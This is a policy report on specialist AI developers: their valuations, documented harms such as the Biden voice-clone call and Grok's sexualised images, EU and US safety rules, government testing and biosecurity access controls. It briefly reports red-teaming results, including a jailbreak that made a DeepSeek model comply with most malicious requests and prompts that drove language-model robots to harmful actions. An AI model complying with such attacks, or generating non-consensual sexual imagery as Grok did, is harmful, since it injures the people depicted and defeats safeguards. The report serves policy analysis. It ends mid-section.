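ElevenLabs has grown fastest in value. Investors valued it at $9 million in 2022, $11 billion in February 2026 and $22 billion in September, when they bought $300 million of shares from its employees. It is in early talks to raise money at a $33 billion valuation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would be 47 times its annualized revenue.

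Much of the growth comes from agents that answer customers' calls. ElevenLabs reported in September that its agents handled more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February, and that businesses accounted for 55 percent of its revenue. The company is independently owned but relies on a general lab for part of its main product. Its standard agent used a Google language model in July.

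Midjourney has never taken outside investment and has annual revenue of about 3.4 billion yuan (roughly $500 million), according to *0融资、年赚34亿！AI生图王者首次出手，买下一家24人的AI占星公司* (晨阳, 2026). In July 2026 it made its first acquisition, a 24-person AI astrology company. General labs have led image generation since 2025, so Midjourney is the best evidence that a firm can fall behind in its field's rankings and keep its customers. But subscribers can be slow to leave, and one year's revenue doesn't show whether they will stay.

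Suno raised over $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, more than double its $2.45 billion valuation in November 2025, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). Investors still value Suno at a lower multiple of revenue than Kling, although Suno leads its field and Kling does not. The most likely reason is the record labels' lawsuits.

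Doubts about demand may also hold the price down. Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, questioned whether enough people would make songs every day, the way they use Spotify or ChatGPT. In Lazarus (2026), *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter*, Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures argues that the real business is people making music for themselves, but her firm owns part of Suno. At the current average of about $150 a year per subscriber, Suno would need another 2 million subscribers to double its revenue, which seems possible if Goldman's doubts are wrong.

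### Researchers leave, and some return

Large labs also lose people to specialists, as Google did to Udio. Covariant's three leading founders had all worked at OpenAI.

Meta's protein team is an unusual case because Meta laid it off. Alexander Rives and several colleagues founded EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024 from investors including Amazon and NVIDIA. In November 2025 the team joined Biohub, a charitable research organisation funded by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan. Rives became Biohub's head of science.

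Other founders have returned to former employers. Conneau worked at Meta years before it bought WaveForms, and Cowen worked at Google before he started Hume AI. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* predicted more of these returns, because the largest companies have the money and computing power that their former employees need. Such returns let a lab explore a field cheaply, because outside investors pay for the early experiments and the lab can hire back the team if the experiments work.

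The largest sums have gone to founders with broader plans. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left and raised $1.1 billion for his startup Ineffable in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. It was Europe's largest first funding round (Fortune, 2026). Google sometimes invests in startups founded by its departing researchers from the start. In August 2026 one of its chief scientists left with colleagues to found a company in which Google will invest (MediaPost, *DeepMind Chief Scientist Leaves To Start A Company Google Will Invest In*, 2026).

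### How many developers the market supports

The most quoted evidence that specialists will keep a place in the market comes from fal, which hosts more than 600 image, video and audio models for other companies. *The State of Generative Media 2026* (Li and Moore, 2026) reports fal's finding that businesses use a median of 14 models in their finished products. It contrasts this with language models, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic receive 89 percent of business spending.

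The two figures measure different things. A studio that uses 14 models could spend 87 percent of its budget on one developer's model and 1 percent on each of the other 13. The count also includes small tools for jobs such as removing a background or enlarging a picture, because studios chain several models together to produce one image. A fair comparison would need the share of media spending that goes to the top three developers, which Li and Moore do not give.

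Nor does a high count show that startups made the models. A studio could pick all 14 from Google, OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba.

Everyone who published these figures has an interest in them. Fal earns money when customers want many models from one place, and its customers already do. Li and Moore work at the investment firm a16z, which has invested in fal, ElevenLabs and Black Forest Labs. The 89 percent figure also comes from a16z, but the firm has invested in OpenAI too, so its interests are mixed. Businesses probably do combine media models, since Runway and Magnific make money from the practice, but this is weak evidence of which developers will last.

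Music looks more concentrated. 中财网's *AI音乐“寄生虫”Suno估值54亿美元 却遭唱片巨头90亿索赔* (2026) attributes 93 percent of the AI-generated music on streaming services to Suno, but doesn't explain who counted or how. Even if the figure is accurate, it overstates Suno's share of use, because Udio keeps its songs on its own site.

The Chinese investment bank CITIC Securities expects fewer than ten developers of video models to survive, with three or four leaders that have different strengths. Its analysts based this on the past 30 years of game engines, the software studios use to build video games. CITIC was one of the lead investors in Kling, so it has a stake in one of the likely survivors. The forecast covers only companies that build models, and a reseller such as Magnific could do well whichever of them remain.

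## What safety rules and evaluators cover today

Most of the rules that require AI developers to test for danger apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover specialist firms such as ElevenLabs and Suno. The harms that have reached the public so far came from both startups and general labs.

### Harms so far, and who supplied the tool

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician in New Orleans to make the recording. The magician told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes with ElevenLabs' software. ElevenLabs suspended the account. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the caller's number, not for copying the voice. A jury later acquitted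 him of state criminal charges.

OpenAI had a similar tool but let only a small group of partners use it. In March 2024 it revealed that Voice Engine, developed in late 2022, could copy a speaker's voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI cited the risks in an election year and advised banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Microsoft and Meta had also withheld voice-cloning systems, so in speech the general labs were fairly consistently more cautious than ElevenLabs. Their caution probably did little to stop impostors, who by March 2024 had been able to use ElevenLabs' tool for 14 months.

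The first widely misused image model was Stable Diffusion, which came from a university group and two startups. Its files were public, so anyone could retrain it on photographs of a particular person. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, examined 11,108 AI-generated images from one forum and judged 2,978 of them illegal. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making fake pictures of identifiable people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded the variants about 15 million times.

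A general lab, xAI, then supplied the tool for a much faster burst of abuse. In late December 2025, X users began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, about 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. X sued the group in 2023, so the group is not neutral, but even a tenth of its estimate would be 300,000 pictures.

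X restricted the feature by mid-January, although reporters still found gaps. It could change Grok for every user at once because the model runs on the company's servers, whereas nobody can recall the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's home computers. In these two cases, what happened afterwards depended less on the type of company than on whether the developer still controlled the model.

No known attack has involved a biological model, so the concern is about what people could do with one. Developers of every kind have released protein models for download, including David Baker's university laboratory, the startup Chai Discovery, Meta and ByteDance. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several general labs founded, says that many biological tools are openly available and others have restricted access. The brief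 concentrates on tools that help people design or optimise biological material, especially when an AI agent operates them, as Claude did in Anthropic's protein campaign.

### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act places duties on any company that offers a "general-purpose AI model" in Europe, wherever the company is based. The Act defines such a model loosely, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

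The figure of 10²³ corresponds roughly to a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

so a billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It regards image and video models as narrower but flexible enough to qualify.

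A model that passes both parts still does not qualify if it can do only a few things well, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less computation. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A developer whose model qualifies must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists safety testing only among the extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, report serious incidents and protect the model files from theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission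 can also designate a smaller model if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

### Seven models under the EU test

The guidelines include worked examples for speech, music, weather and several other kinds of model, but none for proteins or robots, so the protein and robot rows of the table are inferences from the general test.

| Model | Does its output count? | Likely result | Reason |
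|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4, reading text aloud | Yes, as speech | Not covered | The guidelines treat text-to-speech as too narrow |
| GPT-Live, conversation | Yes, as speech | Covered | It can talk about almost anything |
| Suno v6, songs | Yes, because sung lyrics are speech | Not covered | The guidelines treat music as too narrow |
| ESMC 6B, proteins | No | Not covered | Amino acid sequences are not language, images or video |
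| MAGI-2, video | Yes | Probably covered | Text-to-video, with training very likely above 10²³ FLOP |
| π0, robot movements | No | Not covered | Movements are not on the list |
| Gemini Robotics, built on Gemini 2.0 | Not the movements, but Gemini's text counts | Probably covered | Google's further training belongs to the original model |

Training with more computation would not bring Eleven v4 or Suno v6 under these duties, because the Commission's examples exclude models that only read text aloud or only make music, even when they are trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. The examples do not mention voice cloning, but a model that reads text aloud in a cloned voice still fits the first description.

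ESMC 6B, the protein language model behind ESMFold2, took 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which meets the first part of the test, but the model does not meet the second. The Commission also could not simply designate it as a systemic risk, because only general-purpose models can receive that label. When Claude ran open protein design tools for Anthropic, the rules covered Claude but not the tools.

Video developers rarely publish their training computation, but the rule of thumb gives a rough estimate. MAGI-2 uses about 28 billion parameters for each token, so training takes roughly 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 600 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens a frame and 24 frames a second, that is about 6,900 hours of video. Compression over time might raise this to about 30,000 hours. A leading video model has almost certainly processed more than that.

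The threshold for safety testing is a hundred times higher, equivalent to about 690,000 hours of video before any compression over time. A company with a large video archive could reach it, but outsiders cannot tell who has. Under EU rules, the developer of a video generator below the threshold must provide some documentation and have a copyright policy, but doesn't have to run safety tests unless the Commission designates the model.

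Two companies whose robot models do the same job can have different legal duties if only one of them built the underlying model. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run, and anything the same developer does to it later is part of the same model. Google's duties for Gemini should therefore also cover Gemini Robotics. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, started π0 from PaliGemma, which Google built. An outside company that adapts a model takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the outside company would have to use more than 10²³ FLOP of its own.

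Stable Diffusion, which figured in so much of the abuse, would probably have escaped the test altogether. Its developers reported using 150,000 hours on chips that can perform about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, the total was

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 5.6 × 10²²

or a little over half the threshold. Newer open image models are larger and more likely to qualify, but free ones get relief. A developer that gives a model away under a genuinely open licence, publishes its weights and does not charge for it can skip most of the documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption disappears if the model poses systemic risk.

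Even with these exclusions, the rules cover many models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI identified at least 201 models at the 10²³ level in July 2025, with another 126 possible. The Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its model evaluation unit then had 36 staff.

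These rules can cover a large developer without addressing the harm in question. Before the scandal over Grok's sexualised fakes, xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions sexualised fakes only among further risks to consider. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

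### California and New York

The American state laws set a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that California's total includes later fine-tuning and that the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

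ElevenLabs has annualized revenue of $700 million, well above California's revenue threshold, but its voice models are too narrow to meet the state's definition of a frontier model. Suno is below the revenue threshold and has no frontier model either. ESMC 6B would need about 420 times its training computation to reach the computation threshold, and it would also have to be general-purpose.

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance.

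New York first defined the largest developers as those that spent at least $5 million on computing for one frontier model and at least $100 million for all their frontier models together. An amendment replaced this with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The change matters little to specialists, since neither version covers a company that has no frontier model. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

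The law also exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Universities released the first systems the public could use in protein structure and robotics, so lowering the threshold alone would not have brought those releases under the Act.

Both states also define the harm narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. The Biden call and the Grok pictures would not qualify, regardless of the size of the model behind them.

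In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

### Washington's lapsed biological threshold and its replacement

The US government once had a stricter reporting rule for one kind of specialist model, those trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) made companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but for these models the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model files and what their safety tests found.

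ESMC 6B's training compute would have been more than twice the biological threshold. But the rule covered only models trained "mainly" on biological sequence data, which is harder to apply to AlphaFold and its successors because they also learn from measured structures. Many useful tools are also too small to reach the threshold. ProteinMPNN, the standard program for choosing a design's amino acids, has under 2 million parameters, and its training took far fewer than 10²³ operations. Halstead warned in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that compute thresholds may miss high-risk biological tools, and argued that such tools may be more dangerous than chatbots.

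President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His replacement order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, concerns hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing and sets no compute threshold.

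A voice, music, protein or robot model would not meet that trigger unless it could also attack computers. A general model that writes code and draws pictures might meet it, but the test would measure only its hacking ability.

The detailed framework is secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which calls it "voluntary" in name only. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the public does not know which models it covers. But Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Any government check on a downloadable model therefore has to happen before the files go online.

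### Rules that ignore the size of the model

A new European rule would have applied to both kinds of sexualised fakes. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that Mayer Brown (2026) dates to 27 July. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, gives 2 December as the start date for the Omnibus's new prohibitions.

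The ban has no compute threshold, so it applies to a lone developer who builds an undressing app on Stable Diffusion as well as to a company the size of xAI. Fines for prohibited practices under the Act can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The ban's reach is less clear for makers of open models that other people adapt. The Act does not regulate purely personal use, so someone who makes fakes privately on a home computer is largely outside it and is subject to criminal law instead.

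Another part of the Act requires developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. This duty began in August 2026, and systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply. It applies to startups such as Suno and ElevenLabs, whose models are too narrow for the general-purpose rules. A mark in the sound file would not have warned voters who answered the New Hampshire call, but it could have helped investigators trace the recording.

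Robots may come under the Act's high-risk rules for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, but those rules do not apply until August 2028.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies to the people who post the images and the platforms that host them, so it gives developers little reason to test image generators before release.

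### What the government institutes test

The UK AI Security Institute, the most experienced government tester, reported in December 2025 that it had evaluated more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its main published results concern language models and cover chemistry and biology, hacking, acting without supervision, resistance to misuse, and effects on users such as persuasion. In 2025 the institute also set up a criminal misuse team with Britain's Home Office, and the team's subjects include AI-generated child abuse images. That work touches on image generators, but it is research on crime rather than routine testing of new image models.

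Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release. For the biology questions, the American team also gave Claude some standard biological software. That kind of test matters because Claude later relied on such tools in its protein campaign.

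CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese language models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. CAISI could download DeepSeek's files, so it did not need the developer's cooperation. It could also download any open protein, video or robot model, but its main published evaluations have dealt with text and code.

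Recent government access has followed the same priorities. The NSA's new benchmark measures hacking. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that Anthropic would give it access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Mythos, also a general model, drew attention for its skill at hacking.

This emphasis makes sense because a model that can find flaws in banking software could do more damage in one day than a cloned voice, and the institutes have few staff. But it means nobody in government routinely tests new voice cloners or video generators before public release.

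### Who tests voices, videos and robots

General labs sometimes invite outsiders to test other modalities. Before launching GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI voluntarily brought in more than 100 external testers, whom it selected itself and who together spoke 45 languages. They tried to trigger problems such as the model imitating a user's voice or identifying people from how they sound.

The best-known independent evaluators mostly work on language models too. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Tests of voice and video products usually come from consumer groups and campaigners after the products are released.

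In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to generate false statements in the voices of well-known politicians with six voice-cloning tools, and got convincing audio in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80 percent. The following year Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six cloning products. Four, including ElevenLabs, required users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to copy the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, took further steps to make misuse harder. All six were specialist products, so startups can add safeguards.

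OpenAI's video app did no better than the voice tools in a similar test. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, prompted Sora 2 with 20 false claims, and it made realistic videos for 16. The sample is small, but it suggests that general labs don't always ship safer products.

Academics have done most of the independent safety work on robots. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used prompts to get all three of the language-model-controlled robots they tested to take harmful actions. The test covered the language models that give robots their orders, but not vision-language-action models. The scores Google has published for its own test of disguised dangerous requests don't cover those models either.

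Music has received the least safety testing. The main disputes there concern copyright, and the courts are handling them.

### Biological tools: a risk index and a count of safeguards

Biology has the most systematic outside assessment of specialist models. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, scored 57 state-of-the-art tools for how useful they could be to someone with harmful aims. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning experts should look at them case by case. Eight of the Red tools are fully open source.

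A Red rating describes what a tool could contribute, not how anyone has used it. The index covers leading tools, so the 23 percent rated Red does not apply to biological models in general. Several of the Red tools can predict which mutations would help a dangerous virus evade immunity. Vaccine researchers want the same predictions, so it is hard to restrict these tools without slowing their work.

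Epoch AI surveyed a wider group of 375 biological AI models and found that only 3 percent, about 11, had any safeguards. The usual safeguards are restricting who can use a model and leaving dangerous organisms out of its training data. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, an open model of DNA. It is hard to say how much such exclusions achieve, because users can train an open model further.

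Many of the 375 models do harmless jobs such as classifying cells and may not need safeguards, so the 3 percent figure may be less alarming than it seems. The share of Red tools with safeguards would be more informative, but combining the two studies cannot provide it because they drew on different lists.

The index is also a snapshot of a field that changes every few months. RAND is building an observatory that will search for new tools, screen them with a language model and pass the worrying ones to experts. It will publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. Developers will also be able to enter a model's characteristics into a calculator that estimates its risk. Using the calculator is voluntary, and RAND does not intend the estimate as a safety certificate.

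## Where oversight and testing should concentrate

Governments have too few evaluators to test every new model. The European Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in August 2026, while Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models in biology alone, nearly all released since September 2024. Researchers and policy writers have suggested concentrating on the largest developers, dangerous subjects, or the places where people obtain models. Shared test centres are another possibility.

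### Watch the largest developers

The case for watching a few large companies starts with the fact that general models trained with more computation usually make smaller prediction errors, and models with smaller errors can usually do more. A more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people come to depend on it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) conclude that training compute is the best first filter for general models, though they don't treat it as a measure of danger. Regulators would use it to choose which developers to question, then test the models to decide what the developers must fix.

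The figure is also practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it. By Heim and Koessler's numbers, one NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching the EU's threshold for systemic risk would therefore take

10²⁵ ÷ (1.9 × 10²⁰) ≈ 53,000 chip-weeks

or about 1,000 chips for a year. Few organisations can pay for that.

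Specialised biology tools need about 100 times less computation than general models, so ten such chips could train one in a year. Many university departments could do this, so a compute threshold low enough to cover these tools would give regulators a very long list of developers. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds suit such tools, because data quality matters more.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between computation and danger is unreliable even for language models. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from 39 to 77 percent in two years. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when answering all make a model more capable while adding little to its total training computation. Hooker also doubts that a separate threshold for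 each field would work. For example, a developer could have avoided the revoked American threshold for biology by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Hooker proposes setting the threshold relative to each year's models and combining it with other measures.

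Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a first filter, which is to select models for further testing. That is a fair defence of thresholds for large models, but it doesn't help with voice-cloning or protein-design models that the filter never selects.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, yet its training compute almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Some dangers, such as the theft of a training method or an employee sabotaging safety systems, have little to do with any particular model. Which companies spend the most also changes more slowly than which models are best. The paper's sample law covers any company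 that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems aside, but a rule that applies to a whole company could cover them too. General labs used narrow models for five of the six first demonstrations, including AlphaFold 2 and Jukebox. The same rule would have missed the first public release in five of the six fields, because startups or universities made those releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that "we do not have any very good answer" for dangerous abilities that spread to models behind the frontier.

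They do consider one danger that involves both kinds of model. A company might own a powerful agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it, and the risk would come from combining them. Anthropic's protein campaign was a benign version of this, except that most of the narrow tools came from outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum cites evaluations in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools. A rule on large companies would cover the agent but not the outside tools.

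The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. The version Lawfare describes would cover all frontier developers, so it would again leave out the specialist startups.

### Follow the dangerous domains

A tool that helps design a harmful virus is dangerous whether it comes from Google or from a three-person laboratory. People who start from this premise want rules based on what a tool can do. Epoch AI's figures support their position. Epoch found documented safeguards in 95 percent of frontier language models but in only 1.4 percent of the other biology models, or about 17. Only 2.3 percent of all models came with a reported test for dangerous abilities. Universities made most of the models, and even the largest training runs for biology models were about 100 times smaller than those at the frontier.

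Carter and Butchello (2026) give the most detailed version of this approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction. They argue that many biological tools add little risk, and that tools at the lowest risk level should be fully open. For the rest, the developer should check who downloads the model files, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. The framework allows more people to use these models over the internet, since those users don't get the files.

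| Risk level | Example | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers proteins or genomes in general, without laboratory validation | People with a verified institution or group | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that escape immunity | The same people, if they have a reason to use it | People with a verified institution or group |
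| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same people, if a specific project needs it | The same people, if they have a reason to use it |

The checks become stricter with each level. An institutional email address may be enough for level 2. Level 3 may require a video call or an identity document, and level 4 may require evidence of the project, such as a grant.

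The main objection is the harm to open science, as in the dispute over AlphaFold 3. When *Nature* published the paper without the code, the structural biologist Stephanie Wankowicz complained in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." The journal replied that it weighs several factors in such decisions, including biosecurity, and pointed to the published pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps. The protesters answered that turning the outline into a working program would take months, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

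Judging by Carter and Butchello's examples, though, AlphaFold 3 would probably be at level 1, free for anyone to download. Its restrictions had more to do with Isomorphic's business than with biosecurity, so the case is better evidence of the drawbacks of secrecy than of those of managed access. Once Google DeepMind began giving the trained model to academics who applied, approval took two or three days (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*), which is a tolerable wait.

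Other drawbacks of restricting access are harder to avoid. Most scientific journals require authors to share their tools, so researchers who restrict access have fewer places to publish. Checks on a user's legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over new ones and those in poorer countries. A university laboratory with high staff turnover may be unable to run the checks. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology questions, adds that users can share passwords and that verifying someone's identity does not show what they intend.

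General labs get similar complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety" when it limited what Claude Fable 5 would do for AI researchers. NTI has pointed out that restricted access can also leave outsiders, including policymakers, knowing less about what a model can do.

A narrower version would restrict the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes five levels of control for training data that could enable a model to make pathogens more dangerous. Researchers would work with the most hazardous data in secure computing environments, where staff could check what leaves. Most biologists' work would not change. The weakness is that much pathogen data is already public. The Frontier Model Forum also raises the possibility that frontier agents could learn to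 rebuild restricted tools from published papers and open software.

Some developers already restrict access. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its protein designer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine research, plans tiered access to its platform of data and tools for pandemic preparedness.

### Act where models are hosted and sold

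Thousands of people publish models, but users tend to get them from a few websites. A host can remove a model or restrict who downloads it, even if the developer is small and the training took little computation. One company, fal, hosts more than 600 image, video and audio models. Rules for hosts and resellers would therefore reach many developers that no evaluator has heard of.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai dealt with harmful uploads. The hosts relied on licences, restricted access, automated checks and openly developed policies. Gorwa and Veale call these measures important but limited. A model is harder to judge than a photograph because it can contain illegal material and also have many lawful uses.

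Sellers of physical goods can help in the same way. Companies that make DNA to order often ask for more paperwork when a sequence resembles a pathogen or toxin, sometimes including approval from the customer's biosafety officer. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, still counts laboratories, trained staff and DNA suppliers as barriers to misuse, but warns that these barriers are weakening, partly because a buyer can split an order or use a supplier that doesn't check orders.

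Open weights make oversight difficult because nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed language models are only about four months ahead of open ones. Even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of the paper's dangerous biology questions. If a permissive open model is nearly as capable as a closed one, the closed model's safeguards offer little protection.

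Companies that rent out computers have more control over the use of large open models than small ones. Stable Diffusion ran on a gaming card, but MAGI-2, which Sand.ai has promised to release, would need about 480 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter. Most people would have to rent a computer to run it, and the rental company could refuse certain uses. Refusing uses wouldn't help with ProteinMPNN, which is small enough to run almost anywhere.

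Hosts and sellers can also stop casual misuse. The magician who made the fake Biden recording used a commercial product and might not have bothered to install an open model, though a determined group would.

### Build a shared test for each modality

CASP, the blind contest in protein structure prediction, is the best argument for shared test centres. Developers' own tests are hard to compare, and small developers often can't afford good ones. CASP gives every entrant the same test, and its assessors also publish what the whole field does badly, which individual companies have little reason to publicize.

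A centre that tests voice cloning could use the same method. It might record 50 volunteers, keep the recordings secret and give each cloning service a short sample of every voice. The centre could then count how many copies fooled the volunteers' relatives or a bank's identity check, and how many services refused to copy a voice without proof of consent.

Voluntary entry is a problem for safety tests. A research group enters CASP because it might win, but a company that enters a safety test mainly risks bad publicity. Some strong developers stay out of comparisons even when there is something to win. Google, Figure and Generalist were missing from RoboArena, a blind test of robot models, and Isomorphic ran its own tests of IsoDDE.

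But a centre doesn't always need permission. It can download open models, as the American government's testers did with DeepSeek's, and buy access to commercial ones, as Consumer Reports did with voice cloners. It relies on developers to volunteer mainly for unreleased models, which are the ones a government most wants to test early. A law could require developers to submit those models, but a regulator would first have to find the developers.

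RAND's planned observatory would find new biological tools without waiting for developers to submit them, but it will screen written descriptions, so it may miss abilities that the developers didn't notice or mention. The two-year gap between CASP rounds would also be too long for most of these fields. The median time between first demonstration and first public use was about a year, so a centre for voices or video would have to test all year round.

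### Dividing 60 evaluators

Suppose a government hires 60 evaluators in addition to those already testing the largest general labs. The numbers below are invented, but two of the waiting times have some basis. Chai-1 appeared about four months after AlphaFold 3, and SecureBio also estimates four months for language models.

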